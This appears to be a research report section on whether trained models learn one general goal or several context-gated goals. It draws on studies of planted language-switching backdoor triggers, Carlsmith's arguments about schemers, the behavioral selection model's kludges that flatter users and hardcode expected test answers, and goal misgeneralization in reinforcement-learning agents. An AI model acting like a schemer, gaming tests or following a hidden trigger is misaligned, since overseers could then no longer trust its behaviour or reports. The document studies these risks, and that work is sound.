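A gate that needs only three parameters may still be unlikely to form. Gradient descent changes those parameters only when the change lowers the loss, so it is unlikely to build a gate if one aim already earns full reward in both contexts.

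### A switch inside real language models

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a switch of this kind in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two triggers during pre-training, each a three-word Latin phrase. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The researchers tested whether these triggers use the parts of the network that normally control the output language.

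They looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on English text containing a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the first French word became. Repeating this for every head gave them the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger. They then found the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice by comparing French and English contexts that contained no trigger. To measure the overlap, they used the Jaccard index:

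J = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list)

The overlap between the two lists of heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would average below 0.01. Many of the language heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the planted phrases are unlikely to have created them. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers use existing language components.

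A follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter model found that the reuse is only partial. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the signal through the model's 32 layers. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the tokens of the trigger phrase, and none contributes more than about 3% of the effect. As the signal passes through the middle layers, classifiers trained to recognise French still label the text as English, even though corrupting the signal at any layer stops the switch. Only the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, using the same component that handles ordinary French.

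The trigger therefore has its own recogniser, and its signal joins the ordinary language machinery near the output. The signal also seems to take its own route through the middle of the network, but the evidence for this isn't conclusive, because in many of the middle layers Kulumba and colleagues could not find a stable direction that represented ordinary French to compare it with.

They also found that the model responds to a broader condition than the planted phrase. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces within the words mostly prevented the switch to French. A network that learns an aim for one context might similarly apply it in others that share only some of that context's features.

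These experiments concern the language of the output, which is much simpler than an aim. Conditional misalignment, where a cue brings out broadly harmful behaviour, is a closer parallel. The developers also trained the models on examples that required the switch, so the results show that networks can attach a cue to an existing ability when the training data require it, but not that they would do so when a single rule fits just as well. Neither study measured how many parameters the switch uses. Reuse also requires the network to have the ability already. Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results for the German trigger, which they attribute to the model's scarce German training data.

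### Pointing to a concept the network already has

Carlsmith argues that a network wouldn't have to encode a second aim from scratch, which might otherwise add a lot of complexity. He is discussing whether schemers have simpler goals than other systems, but the argument also applies to how much complexity an extra goal adds.

He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, to understand what people write and what its training rewards, so the relevant figure is the number of extra parameters it needs to use that concept as a goal.

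A model's goal can be pictured as a pointer into its internal database of concepts, with an instruction to pursue whatever is stored at that location. Carlsmith imagines "pleasure" at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at location 125,355. The pointer to wabi-sabi is slightly longer because its location number has more digits, but it doesn't have to repeat what the model knows about Japanese aesthetics.

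Now suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) that could become goals. A different string of 50 binary digits is enough to label each one, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing an average concept over the very cheapest one adds at most about 50 parameters:

50 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 20,000,000,000

This is one twenty-billionth of the model. By the same reasoning, a conditional goal would need a pointer to the second aim, a pointer to the context that activates it, and the gate.

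Carlsmith doubts that this estimate should rely on the picture of pointers and databases, and he expects the details to be tricky. The calculation assumes that the network's code is reasonably efficient and that the goal takes about an average number of parameters to represent. He also notes that making a system pursue a concept may involve more than storing the concept's location, and that little is known about what it takes. Different goals may also require different reasoning. A schemer, for example, has to work out when to behave well and when to defect, which could take more parameters. A planner with a conditional goal might likewise need more parameters to handle long tasks that move between contexts.

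### Seventy bits as a fraction and as a factor

The invented numbers from the comparison of planners and heuristics can show what this means for simplicity bias. Suppose one system has a single goal and another has the same goal with one exception:

| | General goal | Goal with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Main goal | 50 | 50 |
| Second goal | 0 | 50 |
| Recogniser for the context | 0 | 20 |
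| Total bits | 10,050 | 10,120 |

The exception adds 70 bits, or about 0.7%. For a network with capacity to spare, this seems negligible. But suppose the probability of a solution with complexity K is proportional to 2^(−K), the exponential form that the sampling experiments suggested. The ratio between the two systems is then

2^(−10,050) / 2^(−10,120) = 2⁷⁰ ≈ 10²¹

The general goal is about a billion trillion times as likely. Both systems need the 10,000 bits for the planner, so those bits cancel out, and it doesn't matter that 70 bits is a small share of the total.

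These verdicts are opposite because they rest on different reasons for preferring simple solutions, both of which Carlsmith considers. The first is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for earning reward. The benefit of a general goal is then whatever reward 70 bits of extra capacity can bring, which is probably close to nothing. The second is that the network favours simple functions even before training starts to select for reward. In that case the absolute difference in bits matters, and 70 bits is enormous.

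Carlsmith finds the first reason more compelling, but the sampling experiments support the second. If the second is right, his figure of one twenty-billionth is less reassuring than it looks, because a 50-bit difference would still change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

### Two corrections to the exponential count

The factor of 10²¹ compares the general goal with one particular conditional goal, and there are far more conditional goals. With 2⁵⁰ possible second goals and 2²⁰ possible contexts, each general goal has

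2⁵⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁷⁰

versions with a single exception. Each is 2⁷⁰ times less likely than the general goal, so together they are exactly as likely. This is a small-scale version of the nearly flat distribution over levels of complexity. Goals with two or more exceptions would raise the total further.

Training removes many of these goals. An exception always survives if its context never came up in training, but otherwise it survives only if the second goal earns as much reward there as the main one. If training covered 999 of every 1,000 contexts, about a thousandth of the 2⁷⁰ exceptions would lie entirely in the remaining contexts, and those exceptions together would have about a thousandth of the general goal's probability.

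The chance of an exception also depends on how easily the network can recognise the context. For an untested context that takes r bits to recognise, adding up all the possible second goals gives

2⁵⁰ × 2^(−(50 + r)) = 2^(−r)

relative to the general goal. For a 20-bit context, this is about one in a million. For a context that takes only three bits, because the network already uses the relevant feature constantly, it is one in eight. On this model, then, an exception is quite likely to exist somewhere if many contexts are untested, but very unlikely in any particular obscure one.

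The other correction comes from the training data, because a single contradicting example rules out a goal, however simple it is. If "answer the question" is the main goal and one coding example requires something else, that goal loses its advantage of 10²¹. This counts only against general goals that the example contradicts, and the aim of winning approval could still fit every example.

Real training is less strict because real data contain mistakes. Suppose 1% of training labels are wrong. Each example that contradicts a goal then makes that goal 99 times less likely relative to one that fits, a penalty of about 6.6 bits. Eleven independent examples would outweigh a 70-bit advantage. Some trained networks favour simplicity more strongly than this calculation implies. In experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, networks kept relying on the simplest feature even when it was less reliable.

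All of this is reasoning by analogy from small Boolean networks. The sampling experiments did not involve goals, and the bit counts here are invented. The conclusion also depends heavily on the strength of the bias. If each extra bit reduced a solution's probability by 7% instead of halving it, 70 extra bits would make a solution only about 160 times less likely. The conditional goals would then be overwhelmingly more likely as a group, because there are so many of them.

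### Shard theory

The calculation so far treats the general goal as the starting point and the condition as an addition. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory suggests that learning may work the other way round. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, describes human values as influences on decisions that are created by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time this produces a "shard" that makes the person more likely to seek out friends in similar situations.

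The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* page extends the idea to artificial networks. It defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens its circuits, making it more likely to activate on similar inputs. Several shards can be active at once, and they "bid" for plans. For example, a shard that formed around drinking juice would favour plans that the person expects to end with juice.

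A shard can influence a choice between plans, so it is more than a fixed response. In this report's terms, shards lie somewhere between heuristics and conditional goals. A presenter on the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would coherently pursue one objective or be "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

If the theory is right, the extra bits needed to encode a condition may be the wrong thing to count. A reward for fixing a bug strengthens whichever features were active while the assistant fixed it, including those specific to code. The resulting aim is tied to coding from the start, and further training would have to extend it to other contexts.

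The best reply is that a shard can have a very broad trigger. In the coding assistant's training, someone judges the output in all three contexts. A shard for winning that person's approval could earn reward in every context, grow stronger than the narrower shards, and act much like a general goal. The theory explains how such an aim could form but doesn't predict how broad it would be. Separate shards might also merge later through the process that Ngo calls value systematization. The theory is also hard to test against its rivals, because there is no precise way to identify a shard in a network or tell where one ends and another begins.

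### Kludges and the behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model is about which motivations would survive training, whatever context they first formed in. It treats an AI's motivations as cognitive patterns that compete for influence. Each pattern leads to actions, and training strengthens or weakens the pattern depending on how much reward those actions earn. To predict what will drive an AI after training, one looks for patterns whose actions during training cause them to be selected.

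Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something closely connected to being selected. *Schemers* pursue selection as a way to gain power. *Kludges* pursue a collection of things that happened to earn reward in training, but not reward itself. For example, a kludge might flatter users in chat and, when coding, write the expected test answers directly into the program.

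All three can behave identically in training, so selection on behaviour can't separate them. Simplicity bias might, and it seems to count against kludges. Suppose a kludge has a 10,000-bit planner and 30 aims, each of which takes 50 bits plus 20 for its context. Its total length is 12,100 bits, against 10,050 for a planner that simply seeks reward. That makes the kludge about 20% longer, and the gap widens with every new type of task that needs its own aim, while "get reward" stays the same length.

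That is the strongest reply to the expectation of kludges, but the comparison leaves out some disadvantages of seeking reward. A reward-seeker has to work out what the graders will reward in each situation, which takes computation that a ready-made aim doesn't require. It also has to understand its own training process. By the time a model understands that process, it might already have useful aims, such as passing the visible tests, and gradient descent would put little pressure on it to replace them if they get as much reward.

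The model also leaves out reflection, which may strongly influence the motivations of AI systems. A system that thinks about its own aims could reorganise them in ways we would not predict from selection during training.

### If-else compromises and gains from trade

An aim could also become conditional through a compromise between broader goals. In *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario about rapid progress in AI, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what goals a fictional system called Agent-3 might have. He distinguishes two ways to combine goals. In a *weighted compromise*, the system cares about both goals at once and trades them off against each other. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and the other the rest of the time.

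He illustrates the difference with a company that normally maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. A company pursuing a weighted compromise between the two would already be donating some of its profits or preparing for local emergencies. This company does neither, because relief has no influence on its decisions until a disaster strikes.

Agent-3 might do whatever earns reward in 95% of cases, and follow its developers' written rules in the 5% where those rules are explicit and unambiguous. Kokotajlo also describes how a conditional aim could grow out of a broader one. A model that wants to be helpful may learn to gather information because that makes it more helpful. Repeating this reasoning every time takes computation, so training could gradually remove the reasoning and make information-gathering an aim in its own right in more and more circumstances.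 The conditional aim then saves running time, even if it takes extra bits to store.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that such compromises would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises, and 40%, 90% and 80% for weighted ones. The categories overlap, so a high figure for one is not evidence against the other. These are guesses about a fictional system, and the forecasters describe themselves as extremely uncertain. Almost any behaviour can also be described as conditional, so a vague prediction of "some if-else compromise" is hard to prove wrong.

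A footnote in the forecast contains a better objection. A system whose goals switch with the context can often get "gains from trade" by changing itself to pursue a weighted combination. Suppose goals A and B each control one context, and each context offers two options:

| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Context A, first option | 10 | 0 |
| Context A, second option | 9 | 8 |
| Context B, first option | 0 | 10 |
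| Context B, second option | 8 | 9 |

An if-else system takes the first option both times and scores a total of 10 on each goal. A system that maximises the sum of the two goals takes the second option both times and scores 17 on each, so merging the goals would be better for both.

This gives a reflective system a reason to merge its goals, but gradient descent would merge them only if the extra benefits also increased reward in training. The system would have to notice the opportunity, be able to change its aims, and have goals that extend beyond the contexts that activate them. If it aims only to answer the current question in chat and only to fix the current program in coding, nothing that happens in one context advances its aim in the other.

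## When small networks learn a general rule and when they learn separate cases

Most of the figures compared so far were invented, but in small networks researchers can observe the outcome directly. They choose a problem that a network can solve either with one rule for every case or by learning many cases separately, and see which solution training produces. None of these experiments measured what a system was trying to bring about, so they bear on goals only by analogy.

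### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on some of these pairs can fit them by storing each answer or by learning the rule, but only the rule gives the right answers for the rest.

Some networks learn separate cases first and a general rule later. They soon get every training sum right, but start getting sums outside the training set right only after much more training. This is called grokking, hence Ngo's phrase "grokking values". *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) traced the later success to a rule built from sines and cosines, which in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

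Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why training would replace one perfect solution with another. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score pulls further ahead. Larger weights can achieve this, but weight decay penalises them. The total loss is

L(θ) = L_fit(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

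where L_fit measures how well the network fits the training answers, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit (a mechanism inside the network) is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers, gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening the rule's circuit and weakening the other.

The rule's circuit must also develop more slowly, or performance on new examples would improve without delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, where training could change only how strongly each influenced the output. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When it was less efficient, it never took over. When both tables were learned equally quickly, performance on new examples improved from the start.

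### A critical dataset size

For logits of a given size, memorising requires a larger squared parameter norm, ‖θ‖², as the training set grows, because each new sum needs its own stored answer. The rule already covers new sums, so the ‖θ‖² it requires stays the same. Suppose each stored answer adds 2 units to ‖θ‖² and the rule takes 3,000 units. Memorising then requires less than the rule if there are fewer than 1,500 sums, and more if there are over 1,500. The compression argument for planners has the same form, but Varma and colleagues were able to test theirs on one-layer transformers that learned modular addition.

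They first measured the weight norm that networks needed to produce logits of a given size. To make networks that could only memorise, they gave the training sums random answers. They compared these with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the sine-and-cosine rule. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the number of sums grew, while the others needed the same norm throughout. The norm needed varied a good deal with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the networks that used the rule.

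If there is a critical size, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when training continues on too few sums. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full set of sums until the networks made no errors, then continued training on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the sums left out fell to almost zero, although nothing in the new training contradicted the rule. The change was sharp and, as they had predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. This resembles the narrowing that Ngo calls value concretization.

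Near the critical size, the two circuits might also end up sharing control. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each. At least six improved late and only partially, and one of these reached 83% accuracy on new sums. The theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them.

### Grokking without weight decay

The explanation relies on weight decay, and the evidence conflicts on whether grokking needs it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, networks did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages complicated solutions. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, while their weight norm rose throughout training.

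*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains grokking differently. Large starting weights put a network in a "lazy" regime, where the kernel K from the theory of spectral bias hardly changes and the network fits the data without learning new features. On this account, grokking happens when the network later leaves this regime, and weight decay can help but is not always necessary. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) accepts that classifiers can grok without weight decay, but reports no known case in which a network that predicts a quantity does so. The 2023 paper developed its account on a problem of that kind, so the disagreement is not settled.

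Weight norm may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and concluded that a fall in the entropy of a network's internal representation is the immediate sign that the network is about to generalise. This entropy is roughly a measure of how many directions the network's activity spreads across.

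Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the rule, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay decreases. Their confirmed predictions make circuit efficiency a good explanation of grokking in networks trained with weight decay. It is less clear whether a critical dataset size exists without weight decay.

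### A threshold in the number of tasks

In modular addition, the rule and the stored answers can both fit the training data perfectly. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, in which a network learned a general method even though learning separate cases would have given a lower training loss.

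Imagine that every town has its own formula for house prices, which multiplies eight features of a house by eight weights and adds up the results. Given a few houses and prices from one town, the network must predict the price of the next house. In the experiment, the features were random numbers, and each task was a list of eight weights, w, with

y = w · x + noise

Raventós and colleagues gave the transformer up to 16 examples from one task at a time. Its parameters stayed fixed while it processed them, so it had to infer the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The researchers varied M, the number of tasks in training.

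One solution is to memorise the M tasks and work out which of them the examples came from. Its estimate of w is an average of the stored tasks,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²)

where eᵢ is the total squared error of stored task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no stored tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

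Here X and y hold the inputs and targets seen so far, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

The memorising solution closely resembles a conditional goal, because it identifies the context and applies what it has stored for that context. Ridge regression, the general solution, also gives different answers in different contexts, but it uses the same procedure in all of them. A comparable goal would be "do what this user wants" rather than a fixed outcome.

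For any finite number of training tasks, the memorising solution has the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer learned that solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To find out which solution it would approach with more training data, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the amount of data without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data made the transformer more like the memorising solution. Above the threshold, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though the memorising solution would have had a lower training loss.

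The transformer's standard training run gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise, with 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each task at the upper end of that range. To test whether it had simply remembered the tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues compared it with a memorising solution whose stored tasks they had blurred by the best possible amount. The transformer did better on new tasks.

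So a network won't necessarily learn to treat cases separately just because doing so gives a slightly lower training loss. With enough different contexts, training might give the coding assistant one general aim even if a set of conditional aims would earn slightly more reward.

### General first, specialised later

A network can also learn the general method and then lose it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters, trained on the same kind of regression problem. With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the model's error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the model specialised in its training tasks. With 362 or more, the model approached ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on 182 or 256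 tasks ended up in between.

To explain this, Carroll and colleagues use a result about Bayesian learning. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the smallest value of

nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameters the solution effectively uses. Researchers estimate λ by nudging the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings work almost as well, λ is low.

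Because n grows faster than log n, complexity matters more with few examples and loss matters more with many. Suppose the memorising solution has a λ that is 100 higher and a loss that is 0.01 lower. The general solution is preferable until about 117,000 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch to memorising comes at about 1.4 million. Adding tasks should delay the switch, because it makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage in loss.

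Carroll and colleagues found that the gap in loss shrank as the number of tasks grew, and that the estimated complexity of the memorising models rose above that of ridge regression at around the point where models began to learn the general method first. But the complexity estimates unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The formula also implies that every model should specialise eventually, but models trained on many tasks never did. They suggest several reasons for this, including limited capacity and too little training, but could not settle on one. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the formula may be only a rough guide to how gradient descent behaves.

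### Predicting the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into numerical predictions. They studied regression, classification and an urn task. In the urn task, the model is given balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next ball. A memorising model identifies which of the D training urns the balls probably came from. A general model estimates the proportion of each type of ball in the urn from those drawn so far.

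They treated the transformer's prediction as a mixture of the two solutions. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

The first term measures the evidence from training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is. The second term is the penalty for its extra complexity:

ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these lengths by compressing the code and data each solution needs. The formula assumes a simplicity bias with the same exponential form as in the sampling experiments on Boolean functions, except that the exponent β lets its strength vary.

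They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the outputs of models from 11 training runs, and used them to predict the outputs under other conditions as well. Across many variations of the regression problem, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions. It did about as well on the urns, and in classification its predictions agreed with the transformer's 92% of the time. Removing either the assumption about complexity or the one about how evidence builds up made the fit worse.

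Setting η to zero gives the time at which a model switches from the general solution to memorising:

N* = [ΔK / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, halving the difference in loss makes the switch take four times as long. More tasks also raise ΔK, so N* should grow faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments confirmed this, although the last two switches departed from the predicted curve.

This is this section's best evidence that a measure of description length can predict which solution a transformer learns. But Wurgaft and colleagues knew the two candidate solutions in advance and could write out the code for each, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. Nobody has a comparable list of the aims a coding assistant might learn, or a way to compress them.

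### Arithmetic by many small rules

Ordinary addition has a short general rule, but Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that large language models do arithmetic in a more piecemeal way. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of the models mattered, they swapped in activity from a different problem, much as Lasnier and colleagues did with attention heads.

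In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers to arithmetic problems. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron contributed a little to the scores, and the correct answer got the highest total.

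Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. In Pythia, they found the same mechanism at every stage they examined, from 23,000 training steps to 143,000. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier general rule, or that the model switched to one late in training.

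These heuristics fall between a table of answers and a full rule for addition. Varma and colleagues note that their account of grokking depends on there being no such intermediate circuits, and that realistic tasks probably involve many kinds of circuit with different efficiencies. A large model could therefore improve steadily by adding heuristics, without suddenly switching to the rule.

There is also evidence for a more unified mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studied some of the same behaviour in GPT-J and found that the model represents each number as a point on a helix. Attention heads bring the two numbers together, middle layers combine them into the point for their sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. This method is close to the rule small networks learn when they grok modular addition.

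Nikankin and colleagues regard such features as only part of the mechanism. The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to one stretch of the helix could look like a separate heuristic when examined alone. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the categories of heuristic, and that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that receives separate digits might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

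### Two networks that draw the same skull

Perfect outputs do not show that a network has learned a general rule. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same nearly symmetrical picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same layout, from random weights, using gradient descent to copy the picture.

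The pictures looked identical, but the networks generated them differently. The Picbreeder network represented the face's symmetry in its early layers and used it for the whole picture. Changing one of its weights could alter the mouth and leave the rest recognisable as a skull. The other network generated the two sides separately and showed no clear symmetry before its output layer. Changing any of its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

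Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because the network encodes the same pattern more than once, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They propose that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons and changed weights in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained. This is evidence against the objection that the symmetry was present but hard to see in individual neurons. A more serious limitation is that each network learned only one picture. A skull has only two sides to unify, so a shared mechanism saves little. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to unify them, but leave this for future work. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference,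 because in earlier work an evolutionary algorithm that aimed at a fixed picture also produced more bloated networks than the original Picbreeder search.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but that does not show whether it uses one counting mechanism or several. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. That might reflect two separate mechanisms, or one mechanism competing with a tendency to write grammatical sentences.

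Later work suggests that the problem depends on details of the network and its training. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions made of reusable parts only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks with more unified representations lose less of what they learned when they train on something new.

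### Diversity, training time, size and regularisation

Four variables recur in these experiments:

| Change | Usual effect | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct tasks or examples | Favours a general solution | Large language models may still use heuristics for arithmetic |
| Longer training | Favours whichever solution has the lower total loss | With many tasks, a model may keep the general method despite its higher loss |
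| Larger model | Favours separate cases | The effect can level off |
| Stronger weight decay | Favours a general solution | Some networks grok without it |

Task diversity matters more than the amount of data. In the regression experiments, extra data from the same tasks favoured the general method only when the number of tasks was above the threshold. Below it, extra data made the general method less likely. The threshold rose fairly slowly as the problem became harder. Raventós and colleagues put it at roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 features, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of features. The exact figures depend on the set-up. Carroll and colleagues also used eight features, but their models settled on the general method with a few hundred tasks.

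Goals may also differ from tasks in how much the network must store for each extra case. Each stored regression task requires eight new numbers, whereas a second goal might need little more than a pointer to a concept the network already has. If so, it could take far more contexts before a general goal saves enough storage to matter.

Longer training has opposite effects in grokking and in regression. When networks grok modular addition, memorising and the general rule both get every training answer right, so further training favours the more efficient solution. In regression, memorising always gives a lower loss than the general rule, so further training tends to favour memorising when there are few tasks. By analogy, longer training might make an assistant's aims more general if one broad aim earned as much reward as several narrow ones, and more conditional if the narrow ones earned more.

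It is unclear whether a general solution can last indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model for four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising in the urn problem even with many tasks, though their formula implies the switch could take almost forever once the two solutions give nearly the same predictions.

Larger models have more capacity to memorise separate cases. The threshold for Raventós and colleagues' small model was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the larger model's threshold. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider models memorised more and were best fitted by a smaller exponent β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. If this trend continued at larger scales, a general goal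 would gain less advantage from its shorter description. However, larger models usually train on more varied data, which would tend to increase that advantage.

Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues' model needed to learn the general method, but it also made the model less accurate. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tests a more direct approach, a training penalty that encourages unified representations. It reports that the penalty made networks for a Picbreeder butterfly image more regular and also helped in a grokking task.

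Applying any of these results to a language model requires counting its tasks, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. The coding assistant's training could count as three tasks (chat, coding work and safety tests), which is far below every threshold in these experiments. It could also count as millions if each request is a separate task.

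## What reinforcement-learning agents end up pursuing

Agents trained by reinforcement learning give more direct evidence about goals, because they take long sequences of actions and researchers can watch where those actions lead. The usual experiment changes the environment after training so that two goals that required the same actions now require different ones. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that gets stuck or wanders aimlessly has failed differently, because its skills did not carry over.

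Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, another goal that correlates with the intended one during training. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so they expect the goal an agent learns to depend mainly on inductive bias. They think agents will tend to learn a proxy if it uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

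### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

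An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. They think the small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show a level where the agent jumps against the end wall forever with the coin in view behind it. They wrote the paper to promote their company's remedy, but these figures are for the standard agent. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a different baseline, a policy that cannot see the coin, so the coin may have slightly influenced their agents.

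In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" both apply in every level, so the agent that went right had learned a general aim, though not the intended one. The result is weak evidence about whether training favours general aims over conditional ones, because both candidate aims were general.

A goal of reaching the end wall would also explain the agents' behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions share most of their layers, yet they learned different proxies from the same training. This makes it harder to predict a system's goal by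 working out which proxy is simplest.

Three other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent goes to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent goes to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

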